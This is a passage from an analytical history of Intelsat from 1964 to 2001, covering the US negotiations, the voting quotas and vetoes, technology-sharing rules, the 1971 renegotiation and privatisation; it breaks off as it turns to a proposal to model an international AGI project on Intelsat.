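Telstar flew at medium altitude, so it soon moved out of a ground station's view. A continuous service needed many such satellites, and each station needed one antenna to follow the satellite in use, a second to pick up the next one, and preferably a spare. Carter remembered a plan for 15 or 16 satellites. In COMSAT History's *Leonard Jaffe*, Jaffe, who managed NASA's communications satellite programme, spoke of 40 or 50 at low altitude. In either case, few developing countries had enough telephone traffic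 to justify such expensive stations. AT&T had little reason to mind, because most of the traffic ran between North America and Europe.

The alternative was a synchronous satellite, which circles the Earth at about 22,300 miles (35,900 kilometres) in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it stays above the same place. Three could cover nearly the whole world outside the polar regions, and a ground station needed only one antenna pointing in a fixed direction. AT&T objected that the distance would spoil conversation. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to the satellite and back down, so a speaker would wait half a second longer for a reply.

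American officials tested this objection in public in the autumn of 1963, at a conference on radio frequencies in Geneva. They ran a telephone line from the conference room to a US Navy ship in Spain, which relayed calls through an experimental synchronous satellite to the United States and on to the UN in New York. For a week, delegates could call their ambassadors at the UN. Many delegates ran their countries' telephone services, and after using the link themselves they could no longer easily argue that it was unusable.

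Carter believed this demonstration settled the choice of satellite. It probably changed opinions, but the American position paper for talks in February 1964 still treated the question as open. Comsat was also working on medium-altitude designs and planned to choose in September 1965.

Documents from 1964 suggest that military needs counted against synchronous satellites, although Forethought lists those needs among the reasons for preferring them, because their ground stations could be simple and portable. The Defense Department had designed a medium-altitude system for itself and was negotiating to share Comsat's. In May, Chet Holifield, a congressman investigating the plan, warned President Johnson that a synchronous system would not meet the military's specifications. The US government therefore had not settled on one type of satellite when it founded Intelsat. The State Department wanted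 a system that poor countries could afford, and the engineering that made this possible was proven during the negotiations.

### The Communications Satellite Act and Comsat

During 1961 American officials argued about who should own the satellite system. The Defense Department preferred a private company because it expected public ownership to require a new law and cause delay. The State Department favoured public ownership because it would look better abroad and leave diplomacy to diplomats. The Justice Department, which feared a monopoly, also favoured public ownership. The compromise was a private company that Congress would create and the government could influence.

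Several senators thought the bill gave away too much to private business and filibustered it. They also worried that it let the company arrange international participation by itself, with only advice from the State Department. The Senate interrupted the debate for extra hearings on foreign policy, where Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued that because the President directs foreign policy, the State Department could take charge of any negotiation important enough to need it. The bill's opponents resumed the filibuster after the hearings, until the Senate voted on 14 August 1962 to cut off debate. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act later that month.

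The Act created Comsat to establish a global commercial system with other countries. Telecommunications companies such as AT&T were to own half the shares and the public the other half. Of the 15 directors, six represented the companies, six the public shareholders, and the President appointed three. The companies could therefore share in the profits and influence the board, but they could not outvote the other directors.

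Comsat came into existence on 1 February 1963, according to its own chronology, COMSAT (1978). It sold $200 million of shares in June 1964, and investors wanted far more than it offered. The company had chosen that amount so that it could pay for an entire medium-altitude system without foreign money. Carter described this as partly a negotiating tactic, since Comsat could tell the British that it did not need their investment.

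### Two years of talks

The Act committed the United States to an international system without describing one. Carter said that when it passed, officials had no plan for the international side. In September 1962, Britain and Canada asked what the Americans had in mind. Some of Carter's colleagues wanted to delay the discussion because the Americans had nothing to say. Carter instead wrote a position paper, which by his count 14 offices and agencies approved. It offered other countries part ownership of the satellites, a say in decisions and a chance to supply equipment. The three governments met in Washington in October, during the Cuban missile crisis.

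Within a month of the Act, the US government had decided to keep the UN and the developing countries out of the negotiations. It expected them to insist on one vote for each country, which would have ended American control, and it feared that the Soviet Union would use a UN conference to cause delay. A few State Department officials favoured such a conference, but Carter and most of the others thought it would debate for years and agree on nothing. They looked for the countries whose traffic would make the system profitable, starting with Western Europe and Canada.

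The countries left out had no opportunity to object comparable to the General Assembly debate that had opened up the IAEA talks. But the Americans could not avoid the UN system entirely, because they needed radio frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which every country has one vote, allocated these. At the Geneva conference of 1963, American officials worried that the Europeans might delay the allocation until their own technology improved, or that developing countries might see no benefit to themselves. The conference nevertheless allotted enough frequencies for a commercial system before it closed on 8 November.

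The Europeans decided early to negotiate together. American telephone companies had always made separate deals with each foreign telephone service, and they and Comsat's first leaders wanted to do the same with satellites. In November 1962 Carter toured Western Europe and spoke to a meeting of its postal and telephone administrations, partly to stop Britain from becoming the interpreter of American plans. He thought his visit helped the Europeans see that Washington could weaken them by dealing with each country separately. The visit also drew their foreign ministries into a subject that only telephone officials had handled before.

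European governments met in May, July and November 1963 to discuss whether to join the American system and on what terms. Twenty-two of them then invited the United States and Canada to Rome on 10 February 1964. The American delegation had no authority to negotiate, and American officials called the meeting exploratory. Carter later admitted that this description was a fiction, because each side was already accepting and rejecting the other's ideas.

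The Europeans proposed sending a joint delegation to the United States. American officials agreed in Rome, but Comsat changed its mind, and the State Department suggested informal meetings with individual governments instead. Egidio Ortona, the Italian diplomat who spoke for the Europeans, replied by letter on 14 March that they were "determined to negotiate in common". A British official told the Americans that the British and French governments agreed on every point and attached enormous political importance to staying together. On 23 March, the State Department told Ortona that an American delegation would come to Europe on 6 April.

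Forethought notes that dealing with one European group was faster than dealing with each country in turn, and on the whole suited the United States. Comsat did not see it that way at the time, and the State Department had to persuade the company to accept the arrangement.

The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought says this was to counterbalance the European group, while Carter said the system needed the three countries' traffic. The two explanations are compatible, and the voting rules support the first. Canada had taken part from the beginning, and Carter and his colleagues met Japanese and Australian officials in Tokyo, probably in February or March 1964.

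The Defense Department's plan to share Comsat's satellites nearly caused a separate quarrel. One version would have reserved half of the system for the American military. The European governments discussed this in March and judged it a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join on those terms. In the summer, President Johnson's telecommunications adviser, James O'Connell, warned him that the plan would make American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. The military eventually built its own satellites, which made it easier for neutral countries to invest in Intelsat.

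Relations between the State Department and Comsat were also tense. Shortly before a drafting session in London, Leo Welch, the former oil executive who headed the company, refused to send anyone unless Comsat's negotiator led the delegation. Comsat was about to sell its shares, and the State Department had to comment on the document describing the risks to investors. Officials drafted a comment saying that Comsat's refusal left no prospect of an international agreement. They read it to Welch over the telephone, and he gave in.

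Nineteen countries attended the final conference in Washington in July 1964. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that the agreements opened for signature on 20 August and that the first 11 countries to sign were Australia, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vatican City. By the end of the six-month signature period, 45 governments had signed, including India, Brazil, Algeria and Indonesia. American officials had hoped that developing countries would join once the terms existed, and Carter said he had kept his fingers crossed until they did.

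### Why the Soviet Union stayed out

The United States officially wanted a single system for the whole world, so it could not openly exclude the Soviet Union. It proposed talks with the Soviets in February 1963 and raised the matter several more times that year, without success. Meanwhile, American diplomats told the Europeans that they would welcome Soviet membership but would not wait for it.

In February 1964, as the talks with Europe sped up, the Soviet government agreed to a meeting. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended holding it in June. By then, he wrote, negotiations with the Europeans should have gone far enough that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". The US government wanted to be seen inviting the Soviet Union, but too late for the Soviets to influence the terms.

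The two sides met in Geneva on 15 June. The Soviet delegates argued that the plan was discriminatory and broke a General Assembly resolution, sponsored by the United States, that called for satellite communications to be open to all countries. They objected that the plan based control on telephone traffic and ignored television. They also complained that the governing committee could impose harsh conditions on countries that joined after the first six months. Chayes replied that American law and the agreements would prevent this. The Americans ended by explaining why the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

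The published documents from these months record no formal Soviet refusal. Forethought suggests that the Soviet Union had little need for the system, because most of its long-distance communication was domestic. The voting terms were another reason to stay out. All the countries that signed after the founders had to share 17 per cent of the votes. Even with the entire 17 per cent, the Soviet Union would have had about a third as many votes as the United States. Intelsat offered it no position comparable to the seat it could expect on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

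### Why the founders agreed to provisional terms

Both sides expected Europe to become a stronger competitor in space. The American position paper for Rome said that US bargaining power might be at its peak in the first years, while the country had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the first system. Carter thought the Europeans feared permanent American domination above all, and that calling the agreements "interim" let them sign without accepting it. Comsat hoped to manage the system so well that nobody would want to replace it.

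The agreements postponed the hardest question, whether a permanent international organisation with its own staff and a general conference should take over. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required a report on this by 1 January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. The members were to aim for permanent agreements by 1 January 1970, but the interim terms stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them. The dates were therefore less of a concession than they appeared, because the United States would keep its votes and Comsat its job if the new negotiations dragged on.

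The negotiators also wrote two agreements. Governments signed the first, which set out the political principles and voting rules. The second, called the Special Agreement, covered payments, charges, contracts and technical information, and each government either signed it or named a telecommunications body to do so. Comsat signed for the United States, and national telephone administrations signed for most European countries. Carter considered the use of two agreements as important as the word "interim", because foreign ministries and telephone officials on both sides of the Atlantic had been competing for control, and each group now had its own agreement.

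The agreements could take effect once two governments had signed without reservation or given their approval, and they took effect the day they opened for signature. The IAEA had needed eighteen ratifications, which took nine months. Intelsat could start with so few members because the American government and Comsat were ready to go ahead with whoever joined them.

The Europeans' one unmet request was for a regular meeting at which every member could speak on equal terms, even if it decided nothing. Welch, who had been troubled by outspoken shareholders at his own company's meetings, refused. Carter thought afterwards that such a meeting would have made the later negotiations somewhat less heated.

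### How votes followed investment

The Interim Communications Satellite Committee governed the system, and Comsat managed it under the committee's direction. Each member had a quota, a percentage that set its share of the costs and ownership and its number of votes. The founders estimated the initial cost at $200 million. The United States, with a quota of 61 per cent, therefore had 61 votes and was to pay $122 million. Vatican City, with 0.05 per cent, had a twentieth of a vote and was to pay $100,000.

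The quotas came from forecasts of each country's international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, the calculation also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because it included calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The agreements list only the resulting percentages, not a traffic formula. A country that used the system more than expected did not automatically gain votes.

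A member needed a quota of at least 1.5 per cent for its own seat on the committee, and nine of the 19 founders had such a seat. Smaller members could combine their quotas to reach 1.5 per cent and share a representative. Sweden, Denmark and Norway together had exactly 1.5 per cent, as did Spain and Portugal, which suggests that negotiators adjusted the traffic forecasts with seats in mind.

New members' votes came from existing members, whose quotas all shrank in the same proportion. But the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 per cent in total. If they reached that limit, each founder would keep 83 per cent of its original quota.

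| Member | Quota in August 1964 (%) | Quota with the 17% ceiling reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.63 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | 6.97 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.06 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.06 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 3.11 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 2.28 |
| Italy | 2.2 | 1.83 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 1.66 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | 1.66 |
| Ten smaller European members | 5.7 | 4.73 |
| Later entrants | – | 17.0 |

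The original American share was 61.0 per cent, and it could never fall below 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6 per cent. The annex to the Special Agreement gives 61.0 in both its English and French versions, the *American Journal of International Law* note lists the same number, and the 19 quotas add up to exactly 100 with it. Forethought gives the share as 60.1 per cent, probably because two digits were transposed. With 60.1, the quotas add up to only 99.1, and the floor would be 49.88 per cent rather than the 50.5 per cent that Forethought gives.

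The difference mattered because the committee decided ordinary questions by a majority of the votes cast. With 50.6 per cent, the United States could still pass a decision that every other member opposed, which it could not do with 49.9 per cent. The ceiling on newcomers' quotas was close to the highest that would preserve this majority, since giving them just over 18 per cent would have reduced the American share to 50 per cent. The floor on the American share depended on the United States continuing to pay. If the system needed more money than planned, a member could decline to contribute its part, and its quota would then shrink.

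### Who could pass or block an important decision

The committee was supposed to seek unanimity. When it failed, fourteen kinds of decision required more than a simple majority. These included the type of satellite, the budget, the charge for using the system, the approval of large contracts and launches, and Comsat's fee as manager. Supporters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, which under the founding quotas meant 73.5 votes (61 plus 12.5).

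The United States had a veto because the other 18 founders had only 39 votes between them and could not reach 73.5 without it. It would have kept that veto even without the 17 per cent ceiling on newcomers. The other members could outvote it on an important matter only if its share fell to 43.75 per cent or less, leaving them with at least 56.25 per cent, 12.5 points more. Forethought describes the ceiling as guaranteeing the American veto, but it actually protected the United States' power to pass ordinary decisions alone.

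If members could not agree within 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5 for the decisions that could have caused delay: the type of satellite for the first global system, and budgets, contracts and launches for the first two phases of the programme. The lower requirement did not apply to charges, Comsat's fee or a newcomer's quota, so the United States could not force those through by waiting.

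| Members voting with the United States | Votes added | Enough at 12.5? | Enough at 8.5, after 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | No |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
| All 15 European members | 30.5 | Yes | Yes |

The numbers look carefully chosen. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly the 8.5 votes that the United States needed after 60 days, while Britain, the second-largest member, was a tenth of a vote short. A quorum also required 8.5 votes more than the largest member's, so the United States and these three allies could meet even if every European member stayed away.

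To block an important decision that the United States supported, opponents needed more than 26.5 of the 39 votes it did not hold, leaving fewer than 12.5 for its partners. Europe's 30.5 votes were enough if nearly all its members stayed together, which gave them a practical reason to keep acting as a group. Blocking a decision took at least five countries. Britain, France and West Germany, with 20.6 votes between them, could do it with Canada and Australia.

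After 60 days, blocking one of the four urgent decisions took more than 30.5 votes. The Europeans had exactly 30.5, so they also needed Canada, Australia or Japan. Any of the three could therefore decide a dispute between a united Europe and the United States, even though Japan, for example, held only 2 per cent of the votes.

Europe's position was likely to weaken as Intelsat grew, because nothing in the rules protected its veto. The founders' quotas shrank with each new member, but the requirement for 12.5 extra votes stayed the same. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, the United States could reach 12.5 with their help and that of Canada, Australia and Japan, without any European votes. The 17 per cent ceiling on newcomers' votes protected the American majority, but if newcomers reached it, the Europeans would have about 25.3 votes and would need almost 12 more to block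 an important decision.

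## Technology sharing and renegotiation in Intelsat, 1964–2001

A country could benefit from Intelsat by using the satellites, owning the earth stations that connected callers to them, winning contracts to build the system, and learning the technology. The interim agreements of 1964 made the satellites widely available and let each country own its earth stations, but they offered much less access to contracts and technology. The definitive agreements, which replaced them in 1973, loosened the rules on technology and ended the American majority.

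### Satellite service and earth stations

Members jointly owned only the "space segment", meaning the satellites and the equipment that controlled them. Each country arranged and paid for its own earth stations. According to the text published by the UK Foreign Office, the governing committee had to approve each station, mainly on technical grounds, and then, where possible, allot it enough satellite capacity to meet its needs. It also had to consider members' quotas when allotting capacity, which gave large investors some advantage if capacity ran short.

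Countries did not have to join Intelsat to use its satellites. Telephone authorities outside the membership could apply for access under both sets of agreements, and the definitive agreements required Intelsat to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. Members therefore joined for the votes, the return on their investment and the rights to technology.

Members received the service they were promised, though later than planned. The interim agreements set a target of basic global coverage in the second half of 1967, and Intelsat achieved it in 1969. Forethought treats the five years from founding to global coverage as a sign of speed. That is fair by the standards of international organisations, but the founders had expected it to take about three years.

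The main obstacle for poorer countries was the cost of an earth station. In 1966 President Johnson told American agencies to promote stations in selected less-developed countries. The White House's *U.S. Assistance in the Early Establishment of Communications Satellite Service* (1966) emphasized persuading these countries to pay for the stations themselves. In 1969, at the conference on permanent arrangements, one delegation complained that countries had to buy their earth-station equipment from the same few developed countries. It proposed that the manufacturers supplying Intelsat pay a percentage of their sales into a technical assistance fund (*Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969). The definitive agreements did not create such a fund.

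### What a member paid and received

Under the interim agreements, a member with a 5 per cent quota contributed $10 million, in instalments, towards the estimated $200 million cost. If it used the satellites, it also paid the same charges as other users. These charges covered running costs, the gradual repayment of members' capital, and a return on that capital. Intelsat credited the repayment and the return to members in proportion to their quotas, regardless of how much they used the system.

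Suppose the charges bring in $50 million in one year, of which $20 million covers running costs, $20 million repays capital and $10 million is the return. A member with 5 per cent receives $1 million in repaid capital and $0.5 million in return, or $1.5 million in total. Its final bill depends on how much it uses the system.

| Member's share of total use | Charges paid | Capital repaid and return received | Net result for the year |
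|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | Receives $0.5 million |
| 5% | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | Pays $1.0 million |
| 8% | $4.0 million | $1.5 million | Pays $2.5 million |

A member whose use matched its investment quota paid exactly its share of the running costs, while one whose quota exceeded its use earned money from the heavier users. Gaps between quota and use could last for years under the interim agreements, because the quotas were based on forecasts.

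The definitive agreements replaced quotas with investment shares, which Intelsat reset every March to match each member's recent use. The minimum share was 0.05 per cent. Members whose shares rose gained votes and had to pay those whose shares fell. If Intelsat's net assets were worth $400 million, for example, a member moving from 5 to 6 per cent would pay $4 million.

### Contracts to build the system

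The interim agreements required Comsat and the committee to buy the best equipment at the best price. If bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, Comsat and the committee were to spread the work among members' companies roughly in proportion to each member's investment quota. The same principle applied to major subcontracts.

American companies held the prime contracts for every generation of satellite that Intelsat launched from the 1960s to the 1980s, and foreign companies took part as subcontractors. If contracts had followed quotas, companies outside the United States would have won 39 per cent of the work at first, and about 49 per cent once later entrants had taken up their full allowance. Pelton (2025) names Hughes Aircraft, TRW and Ford Aerospace among the manufacturers, and writes that American aerospace companies already had the engineers, test laboratories and clean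 rooms that the work required, so they could often win without favouritism. But awarding contracts for existing ability tends to preserve a technological lead, and other members were helping to pay for American companies to gain experience.

The definitive agreements required open international tenders and dropped the link between contracts and members' shares. If bids tied, Intelsat had to choose the one that would encourage worldwide competition. Countries that wanted a guaranteed return for their industries did not get one, although the new tie-break could help a newcomer against an established American supplier.

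### Inventions and technical data

Intelsat's interim agreements gave members narrower rights than the free access to all inventions and technical data that Forethought lists among the benefits of membership. Contractors had to disclose inventions that came directly from their work for Intelsat. Companies in any member country could use these inventions without paying royalties, but only to make or use equipment for Intelsat's own space segment. If the work incorporated a contractor's earlier invention, other companies could use that invention on "fair and reasonable terms", and only as far as they needed it to exercise their royalty-free rights.

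If an American company developed a new antenna under an Intelsat contract, a German company could study the design and use it free in a part for an Intelsat satellite. But the agreements gave it no right to use the design in a German satellite. Since American companies won the prime contracts, they probably gained the most from the free rights despite needing them least.

The agreements also left out rockets; members did not pay to develop them and had no right to see inventions connected with them. Contracts that Comsat had signed before August 1964, including the one for the first satellite, were also exempt from the disclosure rules, although Comsat had to try to obtain the information. Members had one other way to learn, which was to nominate technicians, subject to Comsat's agreement, to help assess satellite designs and specifications.

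The definitive agreements were more generous. Members could use the inventions free of charge for earth stations as well as for Intelsat's satellites, and for any other purpose, including a separate satellite system, if they agreed on a fair price with the owner. Contractors normally kept ownership of what they invented, and Intelsat had to offer its rights to all members on equal terms. A European company could now legally use what it learned from Intelsat in a European satellite, but by then it had fallen another seven or eight years behind.

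### The American limits on sharing

Some of the most important restrictions came from American policy rather than the Intelsat agreements. The United States controlled exports of military technology, and Intelsat membership did not exempt a country from these controls. Forethought notes that Intelsat, as an international organisation, struggled to get technical information from military satellite systems.

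The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965) set out a policy on foreign governments and companies that asked for American help with communications satellites. To protect the single global system, it barred American agencies from helping to build commercial rivals to Intelsat. President Johnson's adviser James O'Connell prepared the statement, and Johnson approved it on 15 September 1965.

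The administration revised the policy in July 1967. Rostow's *Policy Concerning U.S. Assistance in the Development of Foreign Communications Satellite Capabilities* again committed the United States to one global commercial system while supporting international cooperation in space. Declassified excerpts of the revised text, which carry the heading of the White House's *NSAM 338* (1965), state that the United States "may decline to make available space technology". Officials could therefore approve some requests and refuse others.

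The United States applied its policy on sharing satellite technology selectively. An American company built Britain's first Skynet military satellites, and NASA launched them starting in 1969. In 1972 NASA also launched Anik, a Canadian domestic satellite built by another American company. Neither system competed with Intelsat for international calls, so the policy seems to have protected Intelsat's market more than it protected American satellite technology.

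### Symphonie and the Ariane rocket

France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build an experimental communications satellite called Symphonie. They planned to launch it on Europa, a rocket that several European countries were developing together. Europa failed repeatedly, and the countries abandoned it in 1973. France and West Germany had to turn to the United States, which agreed to launch Symphonie on the condition that they not use it commercially. American rockets put two Symphonie satellites into orbit, in December 1974 and August 1975.

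European advocates of an independent launcher have often cited this condition as the reason Europe built the Ariane rocket. The timing gives this claim some support. When European ministers approved Ariane in July 1973, they already knew that the United States would restrict commercial launches and that Europa had failed. Without their own rocket, they would have needed American permission to enter a market that Intelsat already dominated.

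But Europe wanted its own rocket before Intelsat existed. The governments behind Europa signed their agreement in 1962, before Johnson's 1965 policy. The United States did not simply oppose their efforts, either. The US State Department records that Washington actively supported both the European Launcher Development Organization, which was building Europa, and its sister organisation for space research. In 1969 the United States also offered to launch European satellites on the Titan rocket.

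The ministers' 1973 decision, a package in which each large country got the project it cared about most, is further evidence against a simple explanation. France led and largely paid for Ariane, while West Germany led Spacelab, a laboratory to be flown on the American space shuttle. Both countries had accepted the same terms for Symphonie, yet West Germany put its main effort into working with the Americans. The launch condition probably strengthened France's case for a new rocket and made other governments less willing to rely on American ones, but it does not explain why France wanted a new rocket to begin with.

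Europe's Ariane rocket first flew in December 1979 and launched a satellite for Intelsat in 1983. In 1988 it carried the first satellite of PanAmSat, a private American company that set out to compete with Intelsat. Whatever Europe's reasons for building Ariane, by then the United States could no longer protect Intelsat by refusing to launch its competitors' satellites.

### The renegotiation of 1969–1971

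The committee delivered the required report on permanent arrangements in December 1968, and the United States convened the conference on 24 February 1969. The United States wanted to keep a single global system and a large role for Comsat. European governments wanted an international staff to replace Comsat, fewer American votes, more work for their industries and the freedom to build regional satellites. Many developing countries wanted a body in which every state had an equal vote.

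The first session lasted less than a month and settled little beyond agenda and procedure. A preparatory committee met three times that year to reduce the number of competing proposals. The breakthrough was a joint compromise that Japan and Australia submitted at the second session, in February and March 1970. A working group spent the rest of 1970 turning the compromise into a draft.

The resulting agreements gave each side part of what it wanted. Comsat would stop managing the system, but only after a six-year transition. Every government would get an equal vote in an assembly, but members would still run the system through a board with weighted votes. Japan and Australia were well placed to suggest such a bargain because they belonged to neither the European group nor the American delegation, and their votes could already decide some disputes between the two.

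The last session opened on 14 April 1971 and agreed on the text in May. Changing an unresolved part of the draft required a two-thirds majority, so the number of countries on each side mattered more than it had in the interim committee. The definitive agreements then needed approval from two-thirds of the interim members, together holding at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half the quotas, so it could still have kept the old terms in force by refusing to join.

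The United States signed the renegotiated agreement on the first day, 20 August 1971. Forethought argues that it had deliberately given up long-term influence to gain speed and control over early choices, especially the type of satellite. By 1971 it had the system it wanted and had less reason to insist on a majority. It also needed other countries to keep sending their calls through the satellites.

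The new agreement entered into force on 12 February 1973, eight days before it would have lapsed. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) shows that it had to enter into force within eighteen months of opening for signature. The founders' target had been three years earlier, and in the meantime the United States kept its majority and Comsat kept its full role as manager.

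### New organs and a ceiling on votes

| Body | Who took part | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One each, with two-thirds needed on matters of substance | Amendments, general policy, opinions on separate international systems |
| Meeting of Signatories | The governments or telephone bodies that invested | One each, with two-thirds needed on matters of substance | General rules on charges, capacity and earth stations, and the limit on capital |
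| Intelsat's Board of Governors | Large investors and groups of smaller ones | Weighted by use, with no governor above 40% | Budgets, contracts, charges and the design and operation of satellites |

The treaty gave each signatory one vote in the Meeting of Signatories, although Forethought describes voting there as weighted by use. Signatories therefore had an equal vote on the general rules that Intelsat's Board of Governors had to follow on charges. The Board still made most of the important decisions. It had about twenty governors for the larger investors and groups, plus up to five for regional groups of small investors.

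A governor's votes depended on use of the satellites for international calls and for domestic calls across the sea or natural barriers, such as those between Hawaii and the American mainland. Other domestic use increased a member's investment but not its votes. If a governor's share of the votes exceeded 40 per cent, the excess was divided equally among the other governors. With twenty governors, for instance, a governor entitled to 50 per cent would have lost ten percentage points, and each of the other nineteen would have gained about half a point, enough to raise a share of 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

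Intelsat's Board of Governors tried to decide unanimously. If it failed, it could take an important decision in either of two ways:

- at least four governors voted in favour, with two-thirds of the weighted votes between them;
- all but three of the governors voted in favour, whatever their weight.

These rules ended the American veto. With 40 per cent of the weighted votes, the United States could stop its opponents from reaching two-thirds, but they could still pass a decision unless at least three other governors sided with it. To pass a decision itself, the United States needed about another 27 per cent of the votes, from at least three other governors. It could also no longer pass ordinary decisions alone.

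Amending the treaty no longer depended on the largest investor either. An amendment approved by two-thirds of the Assembly could take effect once it was ratified by two-thirds of the member states with two-thirds of the investment, or by 85 per cent of the states regardless of their investment. It then bound every remaining member, including those that had voted against it.

### The end of Comsat's management

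Intelsat transferred management from Comsat slowly, in carefully planned stages. It first appointed a Secretary General, who took over accounts, legal matters and other administration. Comsat continued to do the technical work under a contract that paid its costs plus a fixed fee. The Secretary General could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company.

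Intelsat's Board of Governors had to study permanent arrangements and commission reports from at least three management consultants in different parts of the world. A Director General had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat until its contract ended in February 1979. After that, the Director General had to contract out as much technical work as practicable, which meant Comsat could still compete for some of its former tasks.

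This arrangement avoided replacing experienced engineers with an untested international staff all at once. It also gave Comsat fifteen years as manager under agreements the founders had called interim. Europe got its international management only after Intelsat had built its global system and chosen several generations of satellites.

### Permission for separate systems

Forethought writes that the interim agreements disallowed regional systems, but the main agreement contained no explicit ban. The preamble stated the aim of a single global system, and American technology and rockets did much to make this aim effective. The definitive agreements repeated the aim and added a procedure for countries that wanted their own satellites.

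A country planning a domestic satellite system had to consult Intelsat's Board of Governors about radio frequencies and orbital positions. It had to consult the Assembly about an international system, and the Assembly also considered whether the plan would cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat or prevent direct links between members through Intelsat's satellites. The Assembly had six months to respond. Military systems were exempt.

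The Assembly could only make recommendations. The article required a member to supply information and consult, but not to follow them. An unfavourable finding might still discourage investors or embarrass a government. The procedure let Europe build regional satellites without leaving Intelsat, and it let the United States continue to speak of a single system.

### A wide membership and a small rival

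Intelsat grew from 45 signatories in early 1965 to more than 135 members by 1995, including states that did not recognise each other. Algeria, Kuwait and Lebanon declared that sharing an organisation with Israel did not imply recognition. The government on Taiwan left in December 1976, and the People's Republic of China joined the following August. The treaty required members to coordinate satellites and pay bills, which was easier for hostile governments than reaching a political agreement would have been.

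The Soviet Union and eight allied states founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. It gave each member one vote, as critics of Intelsat had wanted, but equal votes could not make up for its lack of traffic, and it remained small. A telephone network is more useful to each user when it reaches more people, and most of the world's international calls began or ended in countries that already belonged to Intelsat. The Soviet Union's absence still had a drawback. Governments created a separate satellite organisation for ships, Inmarsat, partly because the Soviet Union and its allies would not join Intelsat.

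Stronger competition came from Intelsat's own members. Domestic systems took some of its business in the 1970s. In the 1980s it faced regional systems, including Eutelsat in Europe, Arabsat in the Arab countries and Palapa, which began as Indonesia's domestic system. In 1984 the United States changed its policy when President Reagan decided that private international satellite systems were in the national interest, which opened the way for PanAmSat.

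Fibre-optic cables were a greater threat to Intelsat's telephone business. The first transatlantic one opened in 1988. During the 1990s Intelsat lost most of its telephone traffic between fixed points to cables and turned to other services, particularly in regions that cables did not reach.

### Was Intelsat a cartel?

Intelsat had nearly all the international satellite business for more than a decade. Most of its owners were telephone monopolies in their own countries, and through Intelsat they jointly set the price of satellite capacity. They often also controlled the earth stations and telephone networks that a competitor would need. A new satellite company therefore had to ask Intelsat's owners for access to customers.

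The United States dominated the early organisation through its votes, Comsat's management and its companies' contracts. Grosselin argues that American governments put collaboration, especially with newly independent countries, ahead of short-term economic gain. That plausibly explains the decision to build a global system rather than concentrate on the more profitable North Atlantic routes. But the United States did not have to give up much, since its manufacturers built the satellites and its rockets launched them.

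In other respects Intelsat differed from an ordinary cartel. It admitted any state in the International Telecommunication Union and was supposed to charge only enough to cover its costs and a return close to the market cost of capital. According to Forethought, the non-discrimination rule also kept prices in poor countries much lower than they would otherwise have been. However, the agreements let telephone companies decide what to charge the public, so cheap satellite capacity could increase their profits without making calls cheaper.

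The complaint about American domination fits the 1960s best. Few companies could have offered a rival service then, and AT&T's plan would probably have served mainly rich countries. The complaint about delayed competition is more convincing for the early 1980s, when private companies were ready to enter the market, but by then the United States had lost its majority in Intelsat. American restrictions on rival systems in the 1960s may have slowed European industry, but it is harder to show that they denied customers a better service.

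Global coverage in 1969 was an achievement, but it does not show that the monopoly needed to last as long as it did. The interim agreements set a date for renegotiating control of Intelsat, but the permanent ones set none for reconsidering its privileged position. A founding agreement with a date for reviewing the aim of a single system might have kept the early benefits and allowed competition sooner.

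### Privatisation

By the 1990s the rule on equal prices was dividing the members. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and the rule then required it to make the same cuts in poor countries, where it had few competitors. Rich countries had less reason to support this arrangement once they had cables and other satellites. The end of the Cold War also left the United States much less interested in using satellites to win friends.

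In 2001 the members transferred most of Intelsat's assets to a commercial company, Intelsat, Ltd. They kept a small intergovernmental organisation, now called ITSO, to see that the company honoured its public-service commitments, including service to countries that depended on its satellites. The governments regarded the orbital positions and radio frequencies they had built up together as a common heritage, and appointed the United States to handle most of the registrations with the International Telecommunication Union.

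Governments found it harder to supervise the company than to transfer the satellites to it. Seventeen years after privatisation, they were still working out how to protect the public service they had once controlled as owners. In the *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2018), ITSO's Director General asked members to approve a standard public-service contract for use when the company gave up its rights to shared orbital positions.

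## The proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI" and the objections to it

In a 2025 report for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar asked how governments should organise a joint project to build AGI if they decide to have one. They proposed Intelsat's early form as a model, though Intelsat had by then been a private company for more than twenty years. MacAskill later published a detailed design and a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

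### The argument from Intelsat

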